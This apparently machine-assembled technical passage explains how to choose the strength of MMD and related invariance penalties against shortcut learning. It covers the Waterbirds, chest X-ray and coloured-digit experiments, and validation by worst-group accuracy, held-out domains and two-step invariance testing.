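The argument applies even when the shortcut and the label are uncorrelated in the training data. Makar and colleagues trained networks on balanced images of birds against backgrounds that were clearly water or land. Networks with an MMD penalty did better than those with a ridge penalty, both with and without a shift. But no method was clearly best when they used the full collection of background photographs, in which water and land are often hard to tell apart.

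### Why the same penalty can be harmful on correlated data

In the source data, 90% of the images on water show water birds, compared with 10% of those on land. A perfect bird classifier therefore labels 90% of images on water and 10% of images on land as water birds. Its outputs are strongly correlated with the background, even though it doesn't use the background to classify birds. An unweighted MMD penalty penalises this correlation.

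Makar and D'Amour give a short general proof. Let f₁ be the average output of the best robust predictor for water birds and f₀ its average for land birds. Because the predictor ignores the background, these averages are the same on water and on land. Its average output is then

- on water: 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₀
- on land: 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₀

The difference is 0.8(f₁ − f₀). It is zero only if f₁ equals f₀, in which case the average output doesn't distinguish the birds. On P° the factor is zero instead of 0.8, so the conflict disappears.

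Makar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear models in Proposition A6. On correlated data, the smallest MMD limit that still admits the best robust predictor is greater than zero, and it grows in proportion to the allowed length of the weight vector.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose a classifier must answer "water bird" equally often on both backgrounds in the 1,000 source images. There are 450 water birds among the 500 images on water and 50 among the 500 on land. Equalising the two rates requires at least 400 wrong answers, so accuracy on these images cannot exceed 60%.

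A classifier can reach 60% accuracy only by using the background. It must get all the conflicting images right and misclassify 400 of the 900 aligned ones, for instance by calling some water birds land birds because they are on water. A classifier that ignores the background can equalise the rates only by answering "water bird" equally often for both types of bird, which gives 50% accuracy. A strict unweighted penalty therefore encourages a classifier to use the shortcut in the opposite direction.

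Tuning λ cannot fully correct this kind of over-penalisation. With an unweighted penalty, lowering λ lets the model use the original shortcut again, while raising it removes useful information or reverses the shortcut. The best λ is a compromise between these errors, and no value makes the penalty equivalent to the weighted one. Ordinary validation is also unlikely to pick a strict unweighted penalty, because its source accuracy is too low, at 60% or less.

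### Weighted, unweighted and conditional penalties

A third form, the conditional penalty, needs no weights. It compares water birds on water with water birds on land, does the same for land birds, and adds the two squared MMDs. A perfect bird classifier gives the same output for all birds of the same type, so its conditional penalty is zero on correlated data as well as on P°.

| Form | What it compares | Penalty on a perfect classifier in correlated data | Main weakness |
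|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | The two values of V, weighted to match P° | Zero | A few images can carry most of the weight |
| Unweighted | The two values of V in the source as it is | Above zero | Conflicts with detecting the label |
| Conditional | The two values of V within each label | Zero | Some comparisons involve very few images |

Fairness research uses related criteria, with V as a sensitive attribute such as sex. The unweighted penalty corresponds to demographic parity, meaning that predictions are independent of V. The conditional penalty corresponds to equalised odds, meaning that predictions are independent of V among people with the same true label.

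The conditional penalty's weakness comes from training in small batches. In the chest X-ray data of Makar and D'Amour, 30% of patients have pneumonia and 10% of those are men. A batch of 64 X-rays includes about two men with pneumonia, and the penalty has to compare their representations with those of about 17 women, but an estimate from two images is mostly noise. On the bird images, Makar and colleagues found that the conditional penalty gave much lower accuracy than the weighted one at a batch size of 16, and more variable AUROC at every batch size.

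The weighted penalty also loses information. In a batch of 64 bird images, about 32 are on water, but the three or so land birds among those 32 carry half the weight, so the effective sample size is only about 12.

Makar and D'Amour suggest choosing between the two by comparing the conditional MMD on the training data with that on the validation data. If the values differ greatly, the network has reduced the penalty only for the images it was trained on, and the weighted form may work better. In their experiment, the weighted form gave more stable estimates.

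### Results on chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues compared the three forms on the pneumonia task, where the patient's sex is the shortcut. The table gives the mean AUROC over five repetitions, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training method | Shifted data | Unshifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted MMD | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Unweighted MMD | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Conditional MMD | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.05) |
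| Weighted loss with ridge penalty | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Ordinary loss with ridge penalty | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |

The unweighted and conditional penalties gave similar scores on both kinds of data, but the scores were lower. Makar and colleagues attribute this to the conflict in Proposition A6 for the unweighted penalty and to unreliable estimates from small batches for the conditional penalty. The weighted MMD network did best under the shift, but its score still fell by 0.10 when the link between sex and pneumonia disappeared. The penalty had therefore not completely removed its reliance on sex.

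The most useful comparison for choosing λ is between the weighted MMD method and the weighted loss with a ridge penalty. Both weight the training loss in the same way, but the ridge version has no MMD penalty, so it is close to the case λ = 0. Its AUROC was 0.01 higher on the source data and 0.06 lower on the shifted data. Selecting between them by source AUROC would therefore favour too small an MMD penalty, although the 0.01 difference on the source could be chance.

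The bottom row is harder to interpret. At the proportions Makar and colleagues state, a classifier that recognised only the patient's sex would have a source AUROC of about 0.86. The ordinary ridge network scored 0.71, so it hadn't learned even the shortcut well. Makar and colleagues trained for only ten passes through the data, and the result varied widely between repetitions.

Makar and D'Amour trained for 50 passes over the data on a similar task and found a clearer pattern. They tested each network on six distributions, in which the share of women among patients with pneumonia ranged from 10% to 95% and the share of men among healthy patients changed with it. Both shares were 90% in training.

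The network without an MMD penalty had the highest AUROC on data like the source, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and reversed. The weighted MMD network did worse on the source than both this network and the conditional one, but it did best on the distributions least like the source. The unweighted network showed the reversed dependence on sex that the bird calculation predicts.

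An analyst who chose among these networks by source AUROC would have picked the one with no MMD penalty. That is too little regularisation for a target far from the source, but it may be right for a target close to it, since the weighted penalty did better only under large shifts. Makar and D'Amour do not report accuracy separately for each λ, so their curves compare methods but do not show which penalty strength is best.

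### When the penalty overwhelms the task

Other experiments varied λ directly. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, trained a small network on synthetic data with a label Y and a nuisance variable D, each either 0 or 1. The network received three numbers:

- Y plus noise
- 2Y + 2D plus noise
- D plus noise

Chevalley and colleagues trained a model with an MMD penalty, froze its representation, and then trained one classifier to predict Y from it and another to predict D. At λ = 10, the largest value they tried, the D classifier was right 50% of the time, so the representation contained no detectable information about D. But the Y classifier was right only 54.2% of the time.

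Chevalley and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a strong correlation between Y and D, which would make low accuracy unavoidable once D is removed. However, Y and D are independent in their equations, as in P°. Subtracting twice the third number from the second cancels D and leaves 2Y plus noise. Combining this with the first number identifies Y about 75% of the time without using D. A λ of 10 therefore removed information that an invariant model could have kept.

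The reason may be sampling noise. Two random samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the measured MMD stays above zero even for a perfectly invariant representation. With 32 examples in each set and a typical similarity of 0.5, the expected squared MMD is about 0.03, which adds 0.3 to the objective at λ = 10. Guessing Y at random gives a logistic loss of only 0.69, so a network can sometimes lower the objective by making all its representations alike, even though it can then no longer predict Y. A large λ is harmless on P° with unlimited data but may be harmful in small batches.

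Chevalley and colleagues found that raising λ beyond 1 could make the representation less invariant on a set of German credit records with gender as the nuisance variable. They call this over-regularisation. At λ = 1, a classifier predicted the credit rating correctly 80.3% of the time and gender 67.0% of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the more common gender (69.0%). No other λ did better on either measure. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chevalley and colleagues kept the best test accuracy reached during training.

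### Combining balanced data with a penalty

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested how the effect of λ depends on what causes the correlation between label and shortcut. They first balanced the training data to make the two independent, then added an MMD penalty at a range of strengths. In three of their tasks, the network had to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, and the shortcut was a band of red or blue noise across the top of the image.

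In the simplest version, which meets the assumptions of Makar and colleagues, balancing alone raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. Adding a conditional penalty then made little difference at any strength, as the theory predicts when the weighted or balanced loss already leads to the robust predictor.

In another version, the colour depended on the digit and the nuisance variable together. It took one value if either was 1 and the other if both were 0. Balancing did not separate them, and worst-group accuracy was 0% on test data where the colour was no longer tied to the digit. Medium penalty strengths raised this accuracy markedly, but at high strengths the penalty overwhelmed the training loss, so λ could be too small or too large.

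A third version added another shortcut, a green cross whose position was correlated with both the digit and the noise colour. Balancing the training data only for noise colour gave a worst-group accuracy of 55.5%. Adding the penalty lowered this to chance, while accuracy on data like the balanced training set stayed steady. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the network then relied on the cross alone. The best penalty strength was zero, but validation on the balanced data would not have shown this.

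In their fourth task, balancing the data does harm, which is the opposite of the lesson from the bird photographs. A language model had to predict whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful, and the shortcut was a set of artificial endings added to common words. Here the text influences the label, whereas a bird's type, which is the label, influences its photograph. The informative part of the text is unrelated to the endings in the original data, so a model trained with an unweighted penalty can still use it. Balancing selects reviews by label and ending together. Because the text influences the label, this selection links the text to the endings, and the penalty then removes useful information.

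The experimental results were consistent with this. On the original data, medium and high penalties made accuracy nearly constant across different strengths of the shortcut. On the balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less constant, and it was lower overall at similar strengths. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input before choosing the distribution for the penalty.

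On CelebA's hair-colour task, a conditional penalty on the original data produced a network that was almost perfectly invariant but performed badly. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, no penalty | 79.1% | 31.4% |
| Original data, conditional penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% |
| Balanced data, no penalty | 83.9% | 67.4% |

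With the penalty, the network's outputs for men and women with the same hair colour differed by only 0.001 on average. Its accuracy on the worst group was still only 14.6%, so it presumably misclassified most people with that group's hair colour, whatever their gender. Schrouff and colleagues take this as a sign that another factor besides gender affects the data. The worst-group accuracy varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points. Even so, an analyst could not have told from the average accuracy or the measure of invariance that this penalty was harmful.

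### When the target has hardly changed

An invariance penalty can also be too large because the expected shift is absent. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. The training data came from hospitals in the US Midwest, West and Northeast, and the target was the South. They used penalties that grow when a model behaves differently across regions, for example when its errors vary more between them. These replaced the MMD penalty on a recorded shortcut.

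λ ranged from a value too small to have any effect to one that enforced the invariance strongly. Performance in the South was best with almost no penalty. For this task, the South differed little from the other regions. A network trained without a penalty on the other three regions had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.878 for one also trained on southern patients. The penalties had no harmful shortcut to remove, so enforcing them only made predictions worse. Ordinary validation is a reasonable way to choose λ in such a case, because similar models do well on the source and target.

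Zhang and colleagues then added an artificial shortcut, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. Plain training gave an AUROC of 0.305, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best of the seven alternative methods reached 0.400, compared with 0.879 for a network without the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues had tuned these methods, including the penalty strengths, on held-out patients from the training regions. The shortcut still worked for those patients, so part of the shortfall may come from penalties that were too weak.

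## Validation by groups and held-out domains

Instead of using ordinary validation, an analyst can score the candidates in one of three ways on data where a shortcut is more likely to fail.

### Three scores and the shifts they detect

- Worst-group accuracy requires auxiliary labels. The analyst divides the validation set into groups by label and auxiliary label, measures accuracy in each group, and takes the lowest.
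- Held-out-domain accuracy requires source data from several domains, such as hospitals or camera locations. The analyst trains on all the domains but one, measures accuracy on the one left out, repeats this for each domain, and averages the results.
- Target accuracy requires labelled examples from the target. Researchers often call this oracle selection, because an analyst who has to choose a model in advance would not normally have such labels.

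Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any new mixture of the same groups, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies. The u-weights, by contrast, estimate accuracy for only one mixture. The worst-group bound assumes that someone has recorded the relevant shortcut and that the images within each group stay the same, so it does not cover a switch from photographs to cartoons.

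Held-out-domain accuracy can reveal an unrecorded shortcut, but only if the shortcut's link to the label varies enough between the source domains. Accuracy on labelled target data reflects every kind of shift, as long as the target does not change after the analyst collects the labels.

A set of coloured handwritten digits shows the difference. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used a version in which a network has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a perfect reader of digits is right 75% of the time. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one source domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the target. With unlimited data, two simple classifiers would get these scores:

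| Score | Uses colour only | Uses shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 85% | 75% |
| Held-out-domain accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 75% |
| Target accuracy | 10% | 75% |

Leaving out a domain does not help here, because colour is a better guide than shape in both source domains. It would help if there were a third source domain in which colour was usually wrong, because a network that had learned to use colour from the first two would fail on the third.

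Leaving out domains can also bias the choice of λ. Each model trains on less data than the final one, and the best ridge penalty for a single feature, τ/β², grows as the number of examples falls. Leaving out one of three equal domains raises this best penalty by half, so the chosen penalty tends to be somewhat too large for the final model. The problem is worse for an invariance penalty that compares domains. With only two source domains, leaving one out leaves nothing to compare, so λ has no effect on training.

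### The cost of small groups

If a model's true accuracy in a group is p, its measured accuracy on m validation examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). When p is 80%, this is 8.9 percentage points for 20 examples and 1.8 points for 500. In the bird source, each conflicting group makes up 5% of the images, so a validation set of 400 images has about 20 in each conflicting group. Having 500 in each would take about 10,000 images.

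Choosing by worst-group accuracy adds two biases. Taking the minimum over groups tends to pick out whichever group was unlucky, which makes a typical candidate look worse than it is. Taking the maximum over candidates then picks out a lucky candidate. Suppose 25 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% in both conflicting groups, do better on aligned images, and make their errors independently. Their average worst-group scores would be:

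| Images per conflicting group | One candidate | Best of 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 89% |
| 500 | 79% | 82% |

With 20 images per group, the winning score is nine points too high, although the winner is no better than the rest. The noise can also lead to choosing a worse model. If one model's true accuracy is 80% in both groups and another's is 70%, the worse model has the higher worst-group score about 13% of the time and ties about 11% of the time. Models with neighbouring values of λ tend to make the same errors, so their scores differ less by chance than this calculation assumes, but the true differences between them are usually smaller too.

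Delzer and Bender studied a much harder case, in which most datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images and the shortcut matched the label in up to 98% of images. At 98%, each minority group had two validation images. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network that is right half the time gets both images right one time in four. They selected models by the average of the four group accuracies, so one minority image could change the score by 12.5 percentage points.

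This selection sometimes led to a worse model. One correction method removes the shortcut's direction from a network's internal representation at a chosen layer. On a version of CelebA's hair-colour task, correcting layer 1 gave the highest validation score, but correcting layer 6 gave the highest test accuracy. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the groups were larger, the selected model had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on test data. A model that differed only in how the method calculated the shortcut's direction reached 81.1%.

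Another of their methods, RR-ClArC, adds an invariance penalty on how much the network's output changes along the shortcut's direction. They tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, together with other settings. On simple synthetic images of squares, test scores roughly followed validation scores among the 20 candidates that scored best on validation. On the follicle images, candidates with similar validation scores differed noticeably on test data, and some did worse than the uncorrected network. Small groups therefore made selection unreliable, though the candidate with the best validation score still did best of the 20 on test data.

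Ordinary validation was no safer. On tissue images from two hospitals, it picked an uncorrected network with 99.0% validation accuracy that scored 55.3% on balanced test data. The network's worst-group accuracy on the same validation set was 0%, so two images per group were enough to show that it relied almost entirely on the shortcut, though too few to rank the better candidates reliably.

### How much the selection rule changes the results

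A published result for a robustness penalty depends on both the penalty and the rule used to choose λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew attention to this in 2020 with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for methods that train on several domains and are tested on a new one. They compared three rules: ordinary validation on data pooled from the source domains, held-out-domain accuracy, and target accuracy. They noted that researchers had often used these rules but rarely distinguished them.

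They also limited each method to 20 queries of target accuracy, one for each combination of settings. They pointed out that the resulting scores can be too optimistic, because the analyst has seen the target, or too pessimistic, because the limit rules out a wider search.

Later work has found large gaps between the selection rules. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that saved versions of a network with high source validation accuracy often did poorly on the target. It argues that shortcuts in the validation data are a major reason why many methods score lower on DomainBed than in their original papers. This explanation helps justify the paper's own selection method, but it also has support from the experiments of Ahuja and colleagues.

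Ahuja and colleagues tuned the same methods by source accuracy and by target accuracy. One of their penalties, from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), grows when rescaling the network's outputs would lower the loss in one of the source domains. The other limits the variance of the network's internal representation. They tried 25 settings for each method, with penalty strengths from 0.1 to 18,000.

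The experiments used two sets of coloured digits. The noisy set is the one described above. In the clean set, the labels are the ten digits, with no added errors. Each digit has its own colour in all or 90% of the source images, and the colours are random in the target images. The table gives target accuracy.

| Penalty | Noisy labels, tuned on source | Noisy labels, tuned on target | Clean labels, tuned on source | Clean labels, tuned on target |
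|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 16.8% | 60.3% | 61.3% |
| Variance | 17.7% | 50.2% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| IRM | 16.5% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| Both | 18.4% | 67.7% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

On the noisy set, the IRM penalty can look useless or raise accuracy by 50 points, depending on the choice of rule. On the clean set, the choice makes almost no difference. In the noisy set, colour predicts the label correctly more often than shape does, so networks that use colour score higher on the source. In the clean set, shape determines the digit, so a network can ignore colour without losing source accuracy.

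The tables do not give the selected strengths, but on the noisy set they were probably too small. The source-tuned IRM networks did no better than networks with no penalty, which suggests that they still relied on colour. A penalty strong enough to suppress all learning would have left accuracy at about 50%, the chance level for two classes. Ahuja and colleagues also increased the source validation set from 2,500 to 10,000 images, but the source-tuned IRM networks still reached only 18.1% accuracy.

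A middle option is to validate on labelled data from a site that is neither source nor target. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, distinguish internal validation, on held-out data from the training sites, from external validation, on data from a site that supplied no training data. They used the same number of examples for both, so that any difference would be due to where the data came from. External validation works even with a single training site, when no domain can be left out.

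How much external validation helps depends on which site is available. In their synthetic experiments with two training sites, Nguyen and colleagues set the strength of the link between the label and the shortcut at 0.9 and 0.7 in training, 0.5 at the external site and 0.3 at the test site, so the external site was between the training sites and the target. For skin-cancer images, they validated on a New York site where 14.6% of images showed melanoma, and tested on sites with 20.8% and 7.1%. Their main results all use external validation, so those results apply to analysts who have a similar intermediate site.

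### Inferring groups without auxiliary labels

Worst-group accuracy seems impossible to measure when nobody has recorded the shortcut. However, a network that relies on a shortcut makes most of its errors on conflicting examples, so those errors carry information about the groups. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use this to select models without any auxiliary labels:

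1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and divide the validation set into two parts.
2. Split the first part into two environments, chosen so that the relationship between the network's predictions and the true labels differs as much as possible between them.
3. Divide each environment by label. With two classes, this gives four inferred groups.
4. Retrain the network's last layer on the second part several times, using different numbers of examples with high and low loss.
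5. Keep the version with the highest accuracy in its worst inferred group.

They compared this with the same procedure using the true groups in the last step. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, measured with the true groups. UrbanCars is a dataset of car images with more than one shortcut.

| Dataset | Plain training | Selected with inferred groups | Selected with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
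| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | 47.4% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| UrbanCars | 18.7% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Inferred groups did about as well as true ones on all three datasets, though their results on Waterbirds varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 0.3 for true groups). This is only indirect evidence about choosing λ, because Ghaznavi and colleagues mainly tuned the number of retraining examples. The standard Waterbirds validation set also has far more conflicting images than ordinary source data, which probably made the groups easier to infer.

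The method fails when the network's predictions carry no information about group membership. On the datasets with shortcuts, the share of minority examples differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. On a set of online comments in which some groups were rare but group membership did not predict the label, the difference was only 0.8 points for the smaller class. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore restrict the method to datasets with shortcuts.

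Inferred groups can also reveal one shortcut but not another. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, 2022) added two shortcuts to images of handwritten digits. In the source data, the colour matched the label in 90% of images and the position of a small black patch matched it in 70%. In the target data, neither was related to the label. They tried penalty strengths of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and compared two ways of forming groups from the predictions of a network trained in the ordinary way.

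One way to form groups is to split the data into a majority and a minority, much as Ghaznavi and colleagues do. The other method sorts the examples by the plainly trained network's predicted probability and keeps dividing them at the median until the predictions are almost unrelated to the label within each group. It then weights the examples so that every group has the same mixture of labels. The formula is the same as for the u-weights, with the inferred group in place of the auxiliary label. The table gives target accuracy for two of the four penalties tested. The best possible accuracy without a shortcut is 75%.

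| Groups and penalty | Ordinary validation | Validation with inferred groups | Target accuracy as the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and minority, IRM | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| Majority and minority, conditional MMD | 51.4% | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Repeated division, IRM | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Repeated division, conditional MMD | 59.8% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

Inferred groups worked as well as target labels for choosing the penalty strength when they came from repeated division, but hardly better than ordinary validation when there were only two. The networks selected with two groups had a source accuracy of about 70%, the same as a network that used only the patch would have, so selection had apparently replaced reliance on colour with reliance on the patch. Chen and colleagues show that the two-group split does not reveal that the patch is unreliable, so neither the penalty nor the validation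 score discourages a network from using it.

Groups are even harder to infer in small datasets. Delzer and Bender inferred them by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the network's predictions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they marked out the clusters by hand. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, they assigned 30 images to one minority group and 12 to the other, but only 6 and 7 of these, respectively, belonged there.

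With the faulty labels, RR-ClArC had an average group accuracy of 57.0% on test data, compared with 68.7% with true labels. Another of the 20 candidates with the best validation scores would have come close to 68.7%. Training with the faulty labels had therefore produced a good model, but validation with the same labels did not select it.

### Whether tuning on target-like labels is fair

Some researchers object to selecting with target labels because, if a method works only when tuned on the target, its score overstates how well it would cope with an unknown shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) extends this objection to worst-group accuracy, arguing that selecting with group labels should count as oracle selection, at least for methods presented as not needing them. By this standard, many published results are too favourable. Ghaznavi and colleagues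 list four methods, including Just Train Twice, that train without group labels but use them to select a model.

The objection is sound for comparisons between methods. A penalty tuned on target labels should be compared with plain training given the same labels, which could be used for more than selection. Deep feature reweighting, for example, retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. When Delzer and Bender tried it with 93 images per group on the follicle data, average group accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. With eight per group on their other datasets, the gains were mostly small.

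This argument has less force for an analyst who has to put a model into use. A hospital can often label some of its own scans before it relies on a model trained elsewhere, and it has no reason to ignore them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* itself uses ordinary validation for fair comparison and accepts that this may not be the best way to choose a model.

The number of target labels needed depends on how much the candidates differ in accuracy. On the noisy digits, source tuning and target tuning led to IRM networks with target accuracies of about 17% and 67%. With 50 labelled target images, the standard error of that difference would be about 8.5 points, so the sample would almost certainly identify the better network. If two candidates near 67% differed by only two points, it would take about 4,400 images for the gap to equal two standard errors. A few target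 labels can therefore rule out a very poor choice of λ, but they may not identify the best value.

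## Two-step selection

Weighted validation, worst-group accuracy and held-out-domain accuracy each rank the candidates by a single number. In two-step selection, the analyst discards every candidate that fails one criterion, then picks the best of the rest by a second. *FaiREE* (2022), a method that adjusts a trained classifier's decision thresholds to make it fair, follows this pattern and notes that it is common in machine learning. For choosing λ, the two criteria are usually invariance and accuracy, and their order can change which λ the analyst selects.

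### Invariance first, then performance

Makar and colleagues put invariance first. They use this procedure to choose both λ and the kernel bandwidth γ of the MMD penalty:

1. Train one network for each combination of λ and γ.
2. Divide the held-out source data into five folds, and compute each network's weighted MMD on every fold.
3. For each network, use a t-test to compare the mean of its five MMDs with zero. Discard the network if the p-value is below 0.05.
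4. Choose the best performer among the networks that remain.

Three values of λ (10³, 10⁵ and 10⁷) and three of γ (10, 100 and 1,000) give nine candidates. Makar and D'Amour follow the same steps and measure performance by logistic loss. In step 2, they compute the same form of the MMD as in training, so a network trained with a conditional penalty has to pass a conditional test.

The table shows how the two criteria work together, using invented numbers for five candidates. The first row is model B from the earlier example, and the third is model A.

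| λ | Source accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Mean MMD | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 92.3% | 73.5% | 0.30 | No |
| 10⁴ | 92.0% | 76.0% | 0.22 | No |
| 10⁵ | 90.8% | 86.0% | 0.03 | Yes |
| 10⁶ | 87.4% | 85.0% | 0.02 | Yes |
| 10⁷ | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 | Yes |

Ordinary validation picks λ = 10³. The first step, the invariance test, removes the two weakest penalties because those networks still represent birds on water and birds on land differently. The test cannot distinguish among the other three. At λ = 10⁷, the penalty is so strong that the network gives the same output for every image, which gives it the lowest MMD but makes it useless. The second step compares performance, which rules out that network and leaves λ = 10⁵.

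In this example, selecting by weighted accuracy alone would also give 10⁵. The invariance test changes the choice only if it detects that a model relies on the background when the weighted accuracies don't show this, for instance because they are too noisy on a small validation set.

### Checking the penalty on held-out data

A ridge penalty depends only on the network's weights, so it has the same value on any dataset. The MMD also depends on the images, and a flexible network can match the representations of its training images across backgrounds without doing the same for new images, much as it can memorise training labels. The training MMD then underestimates the true MMD, so Makar and colleagues recompute the MMD on held-out data.

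Makar and D'Amour looked for this effect in their X-ray networks by plotting the MMD on training, validation and test data. They drew the test data from the source distribution, so any gap came from estimation error, not a shift. The training MMD predicted the test MMD fairly well for networks with the weighted penalty, but less well for those with the conditional penalty. The weighted penalty also gave more similar MMDs for patients with and without pneumonia.

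An analyst who relied on the training MMD would therefore tend to accept penalties that are too weak. The validation MMD corrects for this overfitting.

### How much selection added in the bird experiment

Makar and colleagues tested the procedure on the correlated version of the bird photographs. They repeated the experiment 20 times and compared five combinations of training and selection:

| MMD penalty in training | Selection |
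|---|---|
| Weighted | Two-step, with weighted scores |
| Weighted | Ordinary validation |
| Unweighted | Two-step, with weighted scores |
| Unweighted | Ordinary validation |
| Unweighted | Two-step, with unweighted scores |

They plot the AUROC of each combination but don't state the values. Most of the gain came from weighting the penalty in training, since both versions with a weighted penalty did better than those with an unweighted penalty. Two-step selection with weighted scores added a smaller gain for each kind of training, mainly on targets far from the source.

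The last combination was fairly robust but performed poorly. It used the same kind of training as the two rows above it, so the difference came from selection. Like the unweighted penalty, an unweighted test on correlated data counts against networks that recognise the birds well. Here the selection procedure probably favoured too strong a penalty because of the unweighted invariance test, which ordinary validation does not include.

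Part of the gain from two-step selection over ordinary validation may also come from weighting the performance score, rather than from testing the MMD. For their other networks, Makar and colleagues describe ordinary validation as choosing the model with the best accuracy on the validation set, apparently without weights. If they did the same here, the two-step version added both the weights and the MMD test.

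Makar and colleagues do not report which λ each procedure chose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary validation picked too large a penalty. The improvement is easier to explain if ordinary validation picked a penalty that was too small. The invariance test discards networks with a high MMD, which usually have weak penalties, so if it changed the choice, it probably replaced a weaker penalty with a stronger one.

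Even knowing the chosen values of λ would not be enough to answer the question without the bandwidths, because a larger bandwidth γ weakens the penalty. For example, a λ of 10⁷ with a γ of 1,000 can penalise the network a hundred times less than a λ of 10⁵ with a γ of 10.

Zheng and Makar's follow-up, *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (2022), extends the method to several shortcuts at once and again uses two-step selection. It does not compare two-step selection with ordinary validation or report the chosen λ.

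In one experiment, they trained networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs in which small black patches served as the shortcut. On source data, their method had an AUROC of 0.91, and two networks with only a ridge penalty both had 0.92. When the link between patches and disease was reversed, their method scored 0.72 and the others 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing among the three by source AUROC would therefore have picked a network with too little regularisation. The evidence is weak, because the 0.03 gap under the reversed link is only about one standard error.

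### Problems with testing for a zero MMD

The t-test divides the mean MMD by its standard error, which is the standard deviation across folds divided by √5. With five folds, a network fails if the result, t, is above 2.78. Suppose two networks both have a mean MMD of 0.02:

| Standard deviation across folds | t | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.09 | Passes |
| 0.01 | 4.47 | 0.01 | Fails |

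The two networks seem to depend on the background equally, judging by their means. The first passes because its measurements are noisier. A high p-value means that the data do not clearly rule out an MMD of zero, which is much weaker than evidence that the MMD is small. A network passes whenever its standard deviation is more than about 80% of its mean.

A small validation set therefore makes the filter easier to pass. If the true MMD is well above zero, quadrupling the size of each fold roughly halves the standard deviation, so the first network would probably fail with more data. An analyst with little data could keep a network that relies on the shortcut and believe it had passed a robustness test.

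The analyst could avoid this by requiring positive evidence of invariance, which means setting the largest acceptable MMD in advance and keeping a network only if the upper confidence limit for its MMD is below that value. A maximum of 0.03 and a one-sided 95% limit would reverse the verdicts in the table. The noisy network would fail with an upper limit of 0.039, and the steadier network would pass with 0.0295. Under the conditions of Makar and colleagues' loss bound, an MMD of at most 0.03 would also keep the loss on any of their targets within 0.06 of the loss on balanced data.

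The t-test can also lead to the opposite error, rejecting a network that ignores the background completely. Sampling noise keeps the measured MMD above zero even for such a network, so the test result can be significant when there is no real difference.

Suppose, for example, that γ is large, so that the squared MMD is roughly proportional to the squared distance between the average representations of the two sets. If a perfectly invariant representation consists of d independent numbers with equal variance, a test on the squared MMD gives a t of about √(2.5d). This is 1.6 for d = 1, 3.2 for d = 4 and 5 for d = 10. The cut-off is 2.78, so with d = 10 the test would usually reject a perfectly invariant network. More data would not help, because the mean and standard deviation of the squared MMD shrink at the same rate.

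The components of real representations are strongly correlated, so the effective d may be small. But a very strong penalty can collapse the representation towards a single number, which passes this test more easily than a richer representation that is just as invariant. The filter may therefore favour larger penalties than it should.

Zheng and Makar replace the t-test with a permutation test, which handles this bias better. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which resembles the MMD but allows several shortcuts of any type:

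1. Compute the HSIC between the network's representations and the recorded shortcuts on the validation data.
2. Shuffle the shortcut labels among the validation images, and compute the HSIC again. Do this 100 times.
3. Discard the network if its original HSIC is higher than nearly all the shuffled values.

Shuffling breaks any link between the representation and the shortcut but leaves the sampling noise, so the HSIC values computed after shuffling show how high the HSIC can be by chance.

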